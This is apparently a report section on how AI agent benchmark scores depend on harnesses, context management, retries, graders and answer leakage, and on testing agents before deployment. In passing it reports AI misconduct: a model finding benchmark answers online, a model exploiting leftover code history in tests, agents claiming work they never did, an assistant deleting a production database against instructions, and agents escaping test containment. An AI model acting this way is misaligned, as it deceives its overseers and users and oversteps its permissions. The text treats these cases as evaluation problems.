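Training agents on stored documents instead of the live web avoids most of the cost and delay. Researchers still disagree about whether these agents then search the live web as well as agents trained on it. Several earlier projects found that they did worse, especially when the collection was a copy of Wikipedia or a general sample of web pages.

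For WebSailor-V2, Li and colleagues compromised by testing algorithms and settings in a simulator built from an offline copy of Wikipedia, then running the final training on the live web. They found that rewards and accuracy followed similar trends in both environments, and that changes which stabilised training in one also did so in the other. This is a good reason to trust the simulator for choosing settings, but it doesn't show that an agent trained only in the simulator would have matched the final one.

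DR Tulu 2 tests that stronger claim directly. On the live web, its simulation-trained version scored 38.2% and its live-trained version scored 35.4%, and Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no gap between simulation and reality. The 2.8-point difference is too small to show that training in simulation is better, but it makes a large disadvantage unlikely for this model and these three areas.

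The results may conflict because the stored collections differ in what they contain. The DR Tulu 2 team began with a set of documents and questions, simulated the searches an agent would probably make, and downloaded the pages those searches found. An agent that followed a wrong lead would therefore find plausible pages about it, much as it would on the web. Training on the same questions produced better agents with this expanded collection than with a fixed one such as Wikipedia. The earlier failures may therefore reflect poorly stocked simulations more than a problem with simulation in general.

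The WebSailor-V2 team hid most timeouts and broken services from its agent because they made training unstable, while *SAIL* counts exposure to tool failures as part of the training. Neither approach settles how an agent should learn to handle failures. An agent that never encountered a timeout in training may cope badly with its first one in real use. Average accuracy on the live web won't reveal this weakness if the search service runs smoothly during the test, but a tester can check for it by making some of the agent's searches fail on purpose.

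## How much of a score comes from the test setup?

GPT-6 Astra has two September 2026 scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%. The main difference between the runs was how much of its own earlier work the harness let the model keep. Several parts of a test setup, including the harness, can change a score by far more than the one-point gaps between the leading models on BrowseComp.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

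ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into small turn-based games without instructions. The agent has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, ran Astra in two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness treats every company's models alike and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for long tasks. It passes the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long conversations, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

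| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Reasoning effort seems to matter a great deal in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the other, so a tester's conclusions about effort would depend on the harness. The run that kept more of the model's work was cheaper at every setting.

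OpenAI had noticed the same thing with an older model two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, but it published only the combined gain, so we don't know how much each change contributed. OpenAI obviously prefers the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra, on questions outside the public set, make the effect hard to dismiss.

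ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness gives the better measure. ARC Prize defends the Standard one because it gives all models the same interface, and because it thinks a truly general AI should be able to manage with its own visible notes. OpenAI argues that a test should match how people actually use the model. OpenAI's argument seems stronger for a company choosing an agent to deploy, as long as the company will turn on the same features used in the test. A shared harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, though it may still favor some models because of how they were trained.

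ARC Prize now labels and publishes both kinds of score, but the labels are easy to lose. OpenAI put the 99.9% in the opening lines of its launch announcement, and a reader who compared it with a competitor's Standard score would greatly overestimate Astra's lead. The same caution applies to the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it reached 100%, but only with the provider adapter.

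Harness effects on web research seem smaller but still matter. *Lost in the Maze* describes a harness that gives the agent separate tools for searching and reading pages, and periodically summarises the agent's progress. With OpenAI's o3, it scored 56% on BrowseComp, eight points above the other open-source harnesses.

A tester can remove this source of variation by using one harness for every model, as Liu and colleagues did for TAE-Bench. Their results support comparisons between models in that harness, but don't show how each model would do in the harness its developer designed for it.

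### When the history no longer fits

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. A research agent that reads dozens of web pages can fill even a large window before it finds the answer. Suppose the agent in the ferry example has read forty pages, has ruled out the *Clara Moss* and is about to run out of room. The harness could respond in several ways:

- **Truncation** drops the oldest messages. The agent may forget that it ruled out the *Clara Moss* and investigate it again.
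- **Masking** hides old tool results but keeps the rest of the history. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) finds that this buys the agent extra turns, but hurts when a hidden page held evidence it still needed.
- **Summarising** replaces the history with a shorter version, which may omit the captain's name because it didn't seem important yet.
- **Discard-all** deletes everything except the question and starts the search again.
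- **Retry** also starts again, but adds a short account of what the failed attempt tried.
- **A searchable log** saves the full history in a file, so that the agent can look up what it has forgotten.

In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) measured how much compression loses. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model under five of these strategies. On a test of recalling earlier details, the version with a searchable log scored 95% to 97%, while versions that threw information away scored at most 21%. The difference was much smaller on research sessions with several questions, where the log beat summarising by 8.8 points. An agent can often finish its research without remembering every detail, or it can find a lost fact again.

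The clearest evidence of how context management affects BrowseComp scores comes from *Iris* (Ziyuan Liu, Hengqi Liu and colleagues, 2026). *Iris* compares the team's two search agents with and without context management, using the same tools, context limit and grader. It also lists results for two agents from other developers.

| Agent | Parameters | No context management | Discard-all | Discard-all and retry |
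|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDSearcher | 30 billion | 42.1% | 57.4% | – |
| FORT-Searcher | 30 billion | 55.9% | 72.2% | – |
| Iris-mini | 35 billion | 64.7% | 82.2% | 85.9% |
| Iris-pro | 397 billion | 72.6% | 88.6% | 90.3% |

Discard-all added 15 to 18 points to every agent's score. That is twice the difference between Iris-mini and Iris-pro without it, even though Iris-pro is 11 times larger. Comparing one agent's score with discard-all to another's without it can therefore be misleading. FORT-Searcher with discard-all scores about as high as Iris-pro without it, but Iris-pro is 16 points ahead when both use it.

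The gain depends on the benchmark. Iris-mini gained up to 21 points on BrowseComp but only 9 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. *Iris* attributes the difference to how often the agent runs out of room, since exam questions depend more on knowledge and reasoning than on long searches.

MaxSail, a search agent from December 2026, uses its own method, VeriMax, to check candidate answers and guide further searching with the results. *MaxSail* (Zeng, 2026) reports 86.9% on BrowseComp for a 35-billion-parameter model with VeriMax. That is 22 points above Iris-mini without context management, but only one point above Iris-mini with discard-all and retry. The second comparison is more sensible because both agents had help, and a one-point gap is too small to show which model searches better.

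No method is best for every agent. In *ClueFlow* (2026), discard-all beat another method with one model on BrowseComp-Plus but lost to it with a different model on BrowseComp. A developer who tries several methods and publishes the best result therefore gains a small advantage over one who tries a single method.

### Is a restart another attempt?

*Iris* describes its discard-all scores as single-attempt results because the agent submits one answer per question. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training open models, argues instead that clearing the history and starting over turns one long attempt into several independent ones. It therefore gives its own agent a single attempt with a fixed budget.

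Suppose an agent answers 65% of questions correctly, answers 10% wrongly, and fills its context window before answering the other 25%. If a restart has the same odds, allowing one per question raises the score to 81% (0.65 + 0.25 × 0.65). With unlimited restarts, the agent eventually answers every question and gets 87% right (0.65 ÷ 0.75), even though it is no better at searching. Real gains would usually be smaller, because the questions that fill the window once tend to be the hard ones.

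Restarts may work partly because long searches get stuck. On BrowseComp, the agent in *Rufus-Air* was right 88% of the time when it finished within 25 steps, 64% when it took 25 to 50, and less than 30% when it took more than 50. Harder questions also take longer, so the difficulty of the questions may explain the drop, rather than the length of the search.

Both positions seem reasonable. Discard-all doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a company can use it in a real product, and a score that includes it reflects what the product can do. *Rufus-Air*'s stricter test is better for judging how much the model itself has learned. But "one attempt" means different things in the two papers, and a reader can't tell which meaning applies from the label alone.

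### Voting, best-of-n and teams

Some testers openly run an agent several times on each question and combine the results. In majority voting, the harness submits the most common answer. In best-of-n, a checker picks the best of *n* attempts. If the checker uses the benchmark's own answer key, best-of-n is the same as pass@k, and companies can't use it for real work because they don't have the answers in advance.

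The table shows what these methods would do for an invented agent with a 60% chance of getting any question right.

| How the tester scores it | Score |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% |
| Vote among five, wrong attempts all give the same answer | 68% |
| Vote among five, wrong attempts all give different answers | at least 91% |
| Best of five, perfect checker | 99% |

Voting works much better when the wrong answers are scattered, because two matching answers are then enough to win. This probably helps on BrowseComp, where there are many ways to be wrong. None of these methods would help an agent that passes the same 60% of questions on every attempt and fails the rest. The gain depends on how consistent the agent is, so we can't subtract a standard amount from a five-attempt score to get the single-attempt score.

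A checker that works without the answer key is more useful but less accurate. *Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.49% on BrowseComp for a 27-billion-parameter agent that checks its own work and tries again under certain conditions. Zeng's 86.9%, by contrast, is the average of eight runs, which makes the score more precise but doesn't raise it.

Agents can also work as a team. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) had agents share their findings in a folder while playing ARC-AGI-3. A team did as well as four times as many agents working separately, and the advantage grew with team size. Sharing helps because once one agent discovers something about a game's rules, the others don't have to rediscover it. But when computing power was limited, or there was no clear sign of progress, separate agents sometimes did better.

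The ten-agent team that raised Claude Opus 5's BrowseComp score by about three points was therefore a modest case. A team's score fairly describes the team, and it is useful to a buyer who plans to run ten agents. But it should be compared with what one agent could score on the same total budget, because otherwise the comparison mostly measures the extra spending.

### When the grader is wrong

Even a perfect attempt can fail if the grader doesn't recognise it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two AI models examined every attempt, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the models disagreed.

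Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of these, the grader rejected a task the agent had completed, and in the other 7 the task was impossible. Another five verdicts were unclear.

| Benchmark | Attempts reviewed | Correct work rejected | Impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

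The type of error depended on how the benchmark worked. WebArena compares answers with a fixed text, and it marked an agent's correct list of five book recommendations as wrong. OSWorld's graders missed valid solutions that their authors hadn't anticipated, and one task required the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery. AssistantBench uses the live web, where search engines stopped working or required visitors to prove they were human. WorkArena checks specific database records and had no errors in this sample, but 24 attempts are too few to rule them out.

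These errors all make agents look worse than they are. If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and its failures resemble those in the audit, about 4 of its 40 failures were really successes and 2 were on impossible tasks. A fairer score would be 64 out of 98, or 65%.

The 15.3% can't be applied to every agent, however. If 2 tasks in 100 are impossible, they account for 5% of the failures of an agent that scores 60%, but 40% of the failures of one that scores 95%. As agents improve, a growing share of their remaining failures comes from faulty tasks. *Iris* gives an example of a faulty question from the Chinese version of BrowseComp. The question describes the Stark family in *Game of Thrones*, and its answer depends on the eldest daughter's second marriage. The agent answered Bolton, but the official answer was Lannister, the family of her first husband. Three setups of the two Iris models all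 got exactly 246 of the 289 questions right, which may mean that faulty questions account for much of what they missed.

Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures, so they could not find attempts that passed but should have failed. Such attempts certainly exist, because a grader that checks only the finished file will pass an agent that took a shortcut, even if the task requires a particular method. We therefore know that graders reject a good deal of correct work, but we don't know whether scores are too low overall.

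The audit is also uncertain. Four reviewers all judged the same 104 attempts, and the share they considered wrongly failed ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Without screenshots, one model spotted 8 cases of rejected work instead of 14, and the other spotted 6 instead of 10. These mistakes are therefore much harder for others to find when a developer publishes only a text log.

### When the answers are on the web

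Researchers usually publish a benchmark's questions and answers so that others can run it. Copies then spread to dataset pages, code repositories and papers. An agent that searches the live web for an unusual phrase from a question may find a page that lists the question with its answer. Its score would then partly measure access to the answers. Unlike answers leaking into training data, this can affect a model trained before the benchmark existed. In March 2026, Anthropic reported cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp and obtained its answers.

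A blocklist is the simplest remedy. *Iris* blocked the dataset and demo pages of Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models. Its harness removed these pages from search results and prevented the model from opening them, even when the model supplied an address from memory. The rest of the live web stays available, but a blocklist covers only the sites that its creators thought to include.

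A fixed document set, such as the one Chen and colleagues built for BrowseComp-Plus, gives the tester more control because the agent can't find leaked answers elsewhere on the web during the test. The questions still come from the public BrowseComp, so a model may have learned some answers in training. A fixed set also can't show how an agent handles changing pages and broken sites.

Private questions protect against both kinds of leak for as long as they stay private. ARC Prize used a "semi-private" set for Astra's scores. But outsiders can't inspect private questions, and the errors in other benchmarks suggest that they should. Dong and colleagues warn that when a company writes private tests from its own work, the answers may be in the documents the agent searches, or somebody may later use the test logs as training data.

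For web research, combining new private questions with a blocklist seems best because it keeps the live web in the test, but the questions need regular replacement, which is expensive. For an agent that works only with internal software, the tester can cut off the outside web.

### What a score needs before it can be compared

These four BrowseComp scores from late 2026 all had different help:

| Agent | Score | What the setup included |
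|---|---|---|
| Iris-pro | 88.6% | Discard-all |
| MaxSail, 35 billion parameters | 86.9% | VeriMax, average of eight runs |
| Bathys, 27 billion parameters | 80.5% | Self-checking and conditional retries |
| Beam | 76.8% | Discard-all, and a reminder to answer before the turn limit |

Beam's reminder, disclosed in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), is minor, but it can help because BrowseComp doesn't penalize wrong guesses. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) is a good example of disclosure. It lists the agent's three tools, 500-step limit, 256,000-token window, limit on each output and use of discard-all.

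Even the meaning of the percentage can be unclear. OpenAI reports scores on OSWorld 2.0 of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores probably include credit for partly completed workflows, because otherwise Sol would have completed five times as many workflows as the earlier GPT-5.5. If so, comparing Astra's 72.6% with Claude Opus 4.8's 20.6%, which counts only fully completed workflows, would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

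A reader who wants to compare two scores needs to know, for each one:

- the exact model, its reasoning effort and the date of the test
- the harness and its version, with the tools and search engine it provided
- the size of the context window and what happened when it filled up
- the limits on steps, tokens and time
- the number of attempts and agents per question, and how the final answer was chosen
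- which questions the tester used, and whether any were left out
- how the grader worked, whether it gave partial credit and how often it was wrong
- whether the agent could reach the web, and which pages were blocked
- the cost of each attempt and of each success

If the setups behind two scores differ in only one of these ways, the gap between the scores may be useful in itself, as with Astra's two harnesses at maximum effort. If the setups differ in several ways, the practical solution is to rerun both models in the same setup.

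## Do test scores predict performance in real use?

Researchers can directly test whether a benchmark predicts how agents will do with real customers or staff by giving several agents the same real work and comparing the results with their benchmark scores. They have published hardly any evidence of this kind for agent benchmarks such as BrowseComp and OSWorld. Most studies compare one test with another, or describe agents in real use without reporting those agents' test scores.

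### What would count as evidence

Suppose an insurer has benchmark scores for six agents and assigns each new claim to one of them at random, so that no agent gets mostly easy claims. Three months later, it measures how many claims each agent handled correctly, how long staff spent correcting mistakes, and how much money went to the wrong people. It could also record the consistency and safety measures that Rabanser and colleagues proposed.

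If the agents rank in roughly the same order as on the benchmark, the benchmark predicts which one is better at this job. It may still be a poor guide to how often they succeed, since an agent that scores 90% might handle only 60% of claims correctly. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) checks its ranking of models against four other benchmarks, including a test of command-line work. Agreement suggests that the tests measure something in common, but they could all leave out the same difficulties. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control robots, acknowledges that its power to predict real results is undemonstrated and that demonstrating it would require a comparison with later incident rates and audits.

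Without such comparisons, people rely on other evidence:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | How organisations use agents and which problems they find common | Whether a different agent would have done better |
| Incident report | That a failure can happen, and often how | How often it happens |
| Randomised comparison | Which agent did better on one organisation's work | Whether the result holds with other tools and tasks |

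### Test scores and later experiments

A study from Meta comes closest to the ideal comparison. Before changing its chat assistant, the company runs an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and others keep the old one. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) checked whether a test without users could predict the A/B results. They ran each version on 4,832 stored conversations, and a classifier estimated how likely the user was to return within six hours. A formula combined this estimate with three other features, including whether the new model belonged to a higher or lower capability tier.

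The researchers fixed the formula, then checked it against eight later experiments containing 113 comparisons. User engagement clearly changed in 68 of these. The formula predicted 58 of the changes correctly and never predicted the wrong direction, while the classifier alone predicted 24 correctly and 31 in the wrong direction.

Much of the formula's success came from the capability tier. When the two versions were in different tiers, 31 of the classifier's 32 predictions were backwards. When they were in the same tier, the full formula caught 25 of 33 changes and the classifier caught 23, a difference that could be due to chance. Meta's teams were also using five other evaluators, and the best of these did much worse than the formula on a shared set of comparisons. One of the five made no correct predictions, so a company's reliance on a test doesn't show that the test works.

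Longer tests seemed to predict better. When Li and colleagues had a simulated user continue some of the conversations, the F1 score of the predictions rose from 68.2% with no extra turns to 81.9% with three, then fell to 76.2% with eight. For the same number of classifier calls, following 250 conversations for three more turns gave better predictions than scoring 1,000 conversations once. However, they picked the best settings on the same data they used to measure the gain, and on a larger set the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

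These experiments also measured engagement rather than success. An assistant that solves a problem in one visit may give the user less reason to return.

*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a similar check on an agent that proposes product changes for A/B tests. A language model's overall ratings correlated with the test results at 0.67, accounting for a little under half of the variation.

### GLM and Opus at Funnel

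armincat (2026), in *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*, describes a randomised comparison at the company Funnel, which uses an agent to analyse its own financial and customer data. Funnel assigned each new task at random to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, or to Claude Opus 4.8. The same model then handled any follow-up work.

GLM averaged 7.8 seconds per model call and Opus 18.1, so GLM would have looked more than twice as fast in a test of single calls. But GLM made 66% more tool calls, about 19 per task compared with 11, and took 14% longer to finish. The extra time probably went to running the tools. If each tool call followed one model call, GLM would have spent about 148 seconds per task on model calls and Opus about 199. GLM would still have finished later if each tool call took about 12 seconds.

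GLM repeated the same database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. In one of these runs, it was trying to get more data from a tool that showed only a 20-row preview. Every call succeeded, so a monitor that checked only for errors would have missed the problem.

armincat also blames Funnel's setup. Some saved instructions referred to tables and fields that didn't exist, the tools' limits were unclear, and nothing stopped an agent from repeating itself. Opus worked around most of these faults. GLM-5.2 later worked well at Funnel, which has since moved to GLM-5.3. The comparison is therefore good evidence about two models in a faulty harness, and weaker evidence about the models in general.

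It is also one company's account, and it doesn't give the number of tasks or how often each model was right. A 14% delay might be worthwhile if GLM's answers were better or much cheaper. The number of tasks matters because the two runaway runs included 367 repeated queries. Across 100 tasks, those queries would add almost four calls to GLM's average, about half the gap between GLM and Opus. Across 1,000 tasks, they would add less than half a call.

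### What organisations report about their agents

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They focused on 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use. Not everyone answered every question, so the percentages are rough.

- 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened.
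- 74% of respondents used human checks to evaluate their agents, and 52% used a language model as a judge.
- 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set of their own and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring.
- 16 of the 20 teams gave the agent a fixed workflow rather than letting it plan freely.

Most of these agents had much narrower jobs than the tasks in long benchmarks. By the formula for compounding errors, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has about a 90% chance of completing ten steps in a row. A company can therefore get good results from an agent that would fail most of OSWorld 2.0.

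Interviewees also described recurring failures. Agents made more mistakes as tasks became more complex, especially when they had to combine different kinds of data, and they were hard to connect to older systems with strict security rules. Some teams kept old models running because a newer one could break their workflows, so a higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee that an upgrade will help. One team's insurance agent got its most important feedback only later, through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

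The survey can't show how often agents fail, because it focused on systems that had reached at least a pilot and left out abandoned projects. Pan and colleagues also recruited partly through their own professional networks. Agents may now have longer and less restricted jobs than they did in 2025.

Public records provide little evidence of whether test scores predict performance in real use. The 2025 AI Agent Index found that developers had disclosed safety evaluations of agent behaviour for only 4 of the 13 most autonomous agents it covered. Incident reports are also likely to miss failures that go unnoticed because agents often report faulty work as finished, as Artificial Analysis found in its tests of office work.

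### The Decodo study of browsing agents

News reports can make a study look more like a field test than it was. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* reported that none of 45 agents got a perfect score, and that agents often reach the checkout but can't complete a purchase. The study came from Decodo, which sells tools for collecting web data.

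*AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes how Decodo gave each product up to two points for each of ten functions, such as filling in forms, making purchases and working across tabs. Decodo first scored how clearly the vendor documented each function, then tested selected claims on real workflows. Claude for Chrome and Amazon Nova Act tied for first with 18 points out of 20.

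Purchases had the lowest average score, 0.43 out of two. Six products earned full marks, so the other 39 averaged about 0.2. But a low score could mean that the product failed, that it wasn't designed to buy things, or that its vendor documented the function poorly, so these scores are not success rates.

The findings on safeguards are more useful to a buyer. Of the 35 products whose vendors documented multi-step work, 51% had no documented confirmation step before irreversible actions. Seven products without a documented confirmation step could also run while the user was away.

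### Experts and automatic tests

The people who maintain a program may reject code even when automatic tests show that it works. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, asks agents to fix real bugs in open-source programs and grades the fixes with hidden tests. In a review published in March 2026, four active maintainers from three of those projects judged 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

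The maintainers also judged human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, the researchers divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed the tests. Some fixes were poorly written or broke other code, and others didn't solve the problem.

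The agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor could have revised the code after comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rejection rate may be lower now. The review is still strong evidence that agents' test scores can overstate how much of their work is ready to use.

Coding tests, like the graders of computer-use agents, can reject valid work. OpenAI attributes this partly to tests written to check one particular change. Such rejections seem to have been rare in the maintainers' sample. The maintainers looked at some fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one problem.

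A maintainer's approval is also an imperfect measure. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 accepted bug fixes in which acceptance poorly predicted later code quality. It also cites a study in which a contributor's ties to the project raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did.

### Real customers instead of simulated ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) repeated τ-bench with 451 people in place of the simulated customer. The tasks, grader and agent (GPT-5.2) stayed the same. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were more polite, gave more details at the start and objected less when the agent made mistakes.

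People also disagreed with the automatic grader about what counted as success. They judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as passes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither verdict is enough by itself, because a customer may not notice an incorrect refund, and the grader doesn't check whether the customer left confused.

Simulated customers can make an agent look better or worse than it does with real people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people attempt 18 of the retail tasks with an agent based on the older GPT-4o. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs, and 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs. Some of the improvement on the tasks it had failed is probably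 luck, because an agent can fail five times in a row at a task it sometimes completes.

The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). A company whose customers differ from the simulated ones could get very different results. In both studies, participants played a role, so they had less reason to be impatient or careful than customers with their own money at stake.

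### When real use is harder or easier

Live websites have obstacles that a controlled test can leave out. *BrowserArena*, which collects tasks from users, found that agents repeatedly had trouble with CAPTCHAs (checks that block automated visitors), pop-up banners and opening web addresses directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 33.3% on ClawBench, a set of 153 everyday tasks on live websites, according to Neurohive's *ClawBench*. It scored 72.5% on OSWorld-Verified, but the tasks differ too, so live websites may explain only part of the gap.

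Some benchmarks are designed to resemble real work by basing their tasks on what people ask agents to do. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) describes ShellBench, whose 100 tasks are based on more than 10 million real interactions with agents. The task files include outdated records and sometimes malicious instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.5%. Of all attempts, 15.7% failed at least one safety check.

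Experts disagree about what a realistic workplace contains. For *WorkWorlds* (2026), two experts separately built environments for the same tasks. Agents' pass rates differed by an average of 6.6 points between the two versions, a third of the gap between the strongest and weakest agents.

Real use can also be easier, because people choose what to delegate and can help when the agent gets stuck. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on METR tasks that take a person about two hours. In real use, it had the same success rate on tasks of about 3.5 hours through Anthropic's API and about 19 hours on Claude.ai, where people can correct the model and break up a long job as they go.

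These figures are less certain than METR's because Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded, using transcripts that can't show whether the work held up later. According to The Decoder, success through the API fell only from about 60% on tasks under an hour to 45% on tasks over five hours. Because the decline is so gradual, overestimating success by a few points would make the 3.5-hour figure much too long.

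An agent's success also depends on who is using it. PPC Land reports that in Anthropic's data from February 2026, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even after accounting for differences in task, model and country. A pilot run by a company's most enthusiastic staff could therefore overestimate how well the agent will work for everyone else.

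## How can long-horizon tool use be tested before deployment?

Published scores come from other companies' tools, tasks and customers, so a company that wants to know whether an agent can do a particular job has to test it on that job. It can start with a copy of its own systems, where mistakes do no harm, then run the agent alongside staff without letting it take any actions, and then give it real permissions a few at a time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a draft method from NIST, the US standards agency, that begins similarly. The tester states the objectives, builds tests for the setting, takes measurements and then questions the evidence.

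In this invented example, a hotel company wants an agent to handle booking changes. Guests send about 10,000 requests a month to change dates, rooms or names. The agent can edit bookings, take payments, issue refunds and email guests.

### Defining the job and the unacceptable outcomes

Some failures are much worse than others. If the agent gives up and passes a request to staff, the company loses a few minutes. If it cancels the wrong booking, a guest may arrive to find no room. The company therefore needs several limits, such as:

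- The agent leaves every record correct on at least 90% of requests.
- It makes a harmful change on fewer than 1% of requests, such as editing the wrong booking or skipping a required approval.
- It never refunds more than $500 without a manager.

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) recommend setting minimum results, called floors, before the test runs begin, so that a company cannot lower its standards after seeing the scores. Missing a safety floor blocks approval, however high the agent's average score. Each profile covers one deployed agent with its particular model, tools and permissions. It lists what the agent may and may not do, the setting in which the reliability claim holds, and the changes that would void that claim.

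The profiles are still a proposal. The September 2026 draft has no test results and doesn't suggest numbers for the floors, so each company has to choose its own. Banks get little help from US regulators, whose April 2026 guidance on model risk leaves out generative and agentic AI.

No amount of testing can show that an agent will *never* do something. Even showing that it happens less than once in 100,000 requests would take about 300,000 runs without a failure. The hotel company should instead have its payment service reject any refund over $500 that lacks a manager's code. Written instructions are a weaker safeguard. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Tests can check that the payment service rejects these refunds and count how often the agent attempts them. In one of Hsu and colleagues' examples,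 a coding agent fails if it even attempts a catastrophic action.

### Building a copy that resets

The test copy of the booking system needs the same tools, policies and permissions as the real one, but with invented guests. It also needs a fixed date, because a fee may depend on how soon the guest arrives. The tester restores everything to the same starting point before each attempt. Otherwise, one attempt might take the last free room and make the next one fail.

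Data left over from earlier attempts can also help an agent. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the code history from previous attempts. In the hotel's copy, an old log might show how an earlier attempt handled the same request.

The booking environment in ThinkingBox-Bench gives an idea of the size needed. According to Li and colleagues, it has eight connected systems and 38 tools, ten of which can change records, but only 98 rows of data. That is large enough to test whether an agent follows a policy, but probably too small to test whether it picks the right guest from thousands with similar names, so the hotel company should add many near-matches.

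Pan and colleagues note that agents under test have sometimes escaped containment and affected real systems. Testers therefore need to check that the test environment is isolated. One way is to try to reach the real payment service from inside that environment before running any agent there.

A copy leaves out whatever its builders didn't know about, and other environments have different weaknesses.

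| Environment | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copy with invented records | Repeated attempts, faults and dangerous requests | Misses quirks of the real system |
| Software vendor's test version | Real screens, error messages and permissions | Often hard to reset, and may differ from the live version |
| Live system | Real guests, data and traffic | Mistakes do real harm, and no two attempts start the same way |

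The copy suits most of the testing. The company can check how realistic it is by running the same 20 requests in the copy and in the vendor's test version, then investigating any differences. Hsu and colleagues want each test result to state how the test setting differed from the real one, including differences in data, permissions and response times.

### Writing tasks and checking the records

In one task, a guest asks to move a stay one week later. The guest has two bookings, and the agent has to find out that the request concerns Booking A, a two-night stay from 12 June. The new dates cost $60 more. The simulated date is 8 June, so the hotel also charges its $25 fee for changes within seven days of arrival. The agent must get the guest to accept the $85 total before it changes anything.

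| What the grader checks | Correct result | A mistake this would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Booking A | Two nights from 19 June, same room type | The agent moves the stay but downgrades the room |
| Payments | One new charge of $85 | The agent charges the guest twice |
| All other bookings | No change | The agent moves Booking B |
| Order of events | Guest accepts the price before the charge | The agent charges first and asks later |
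| Final message | Correct dates and price | The agent changes the booking correctly but tells the guest the wrong date |

The check on other bookings should compare the whole database before and after the attempt, because nobody can list every unwanted change in advance. The final message needs its own check because it can be wrong even when the database is right. Agents also report changes they never made. Kundu and Milletari describe one that told a traveller it had added a request for a quiet room, although the special requests field was still empty.

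Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers didn't expect. That advice works for steps such as looking up a booking, but a test should still check that the agent gets any required consent or approval before it acts. An agent that charges the guest before asking could leave the same final records as one that asks first, unless the system also records when the guest agreed.

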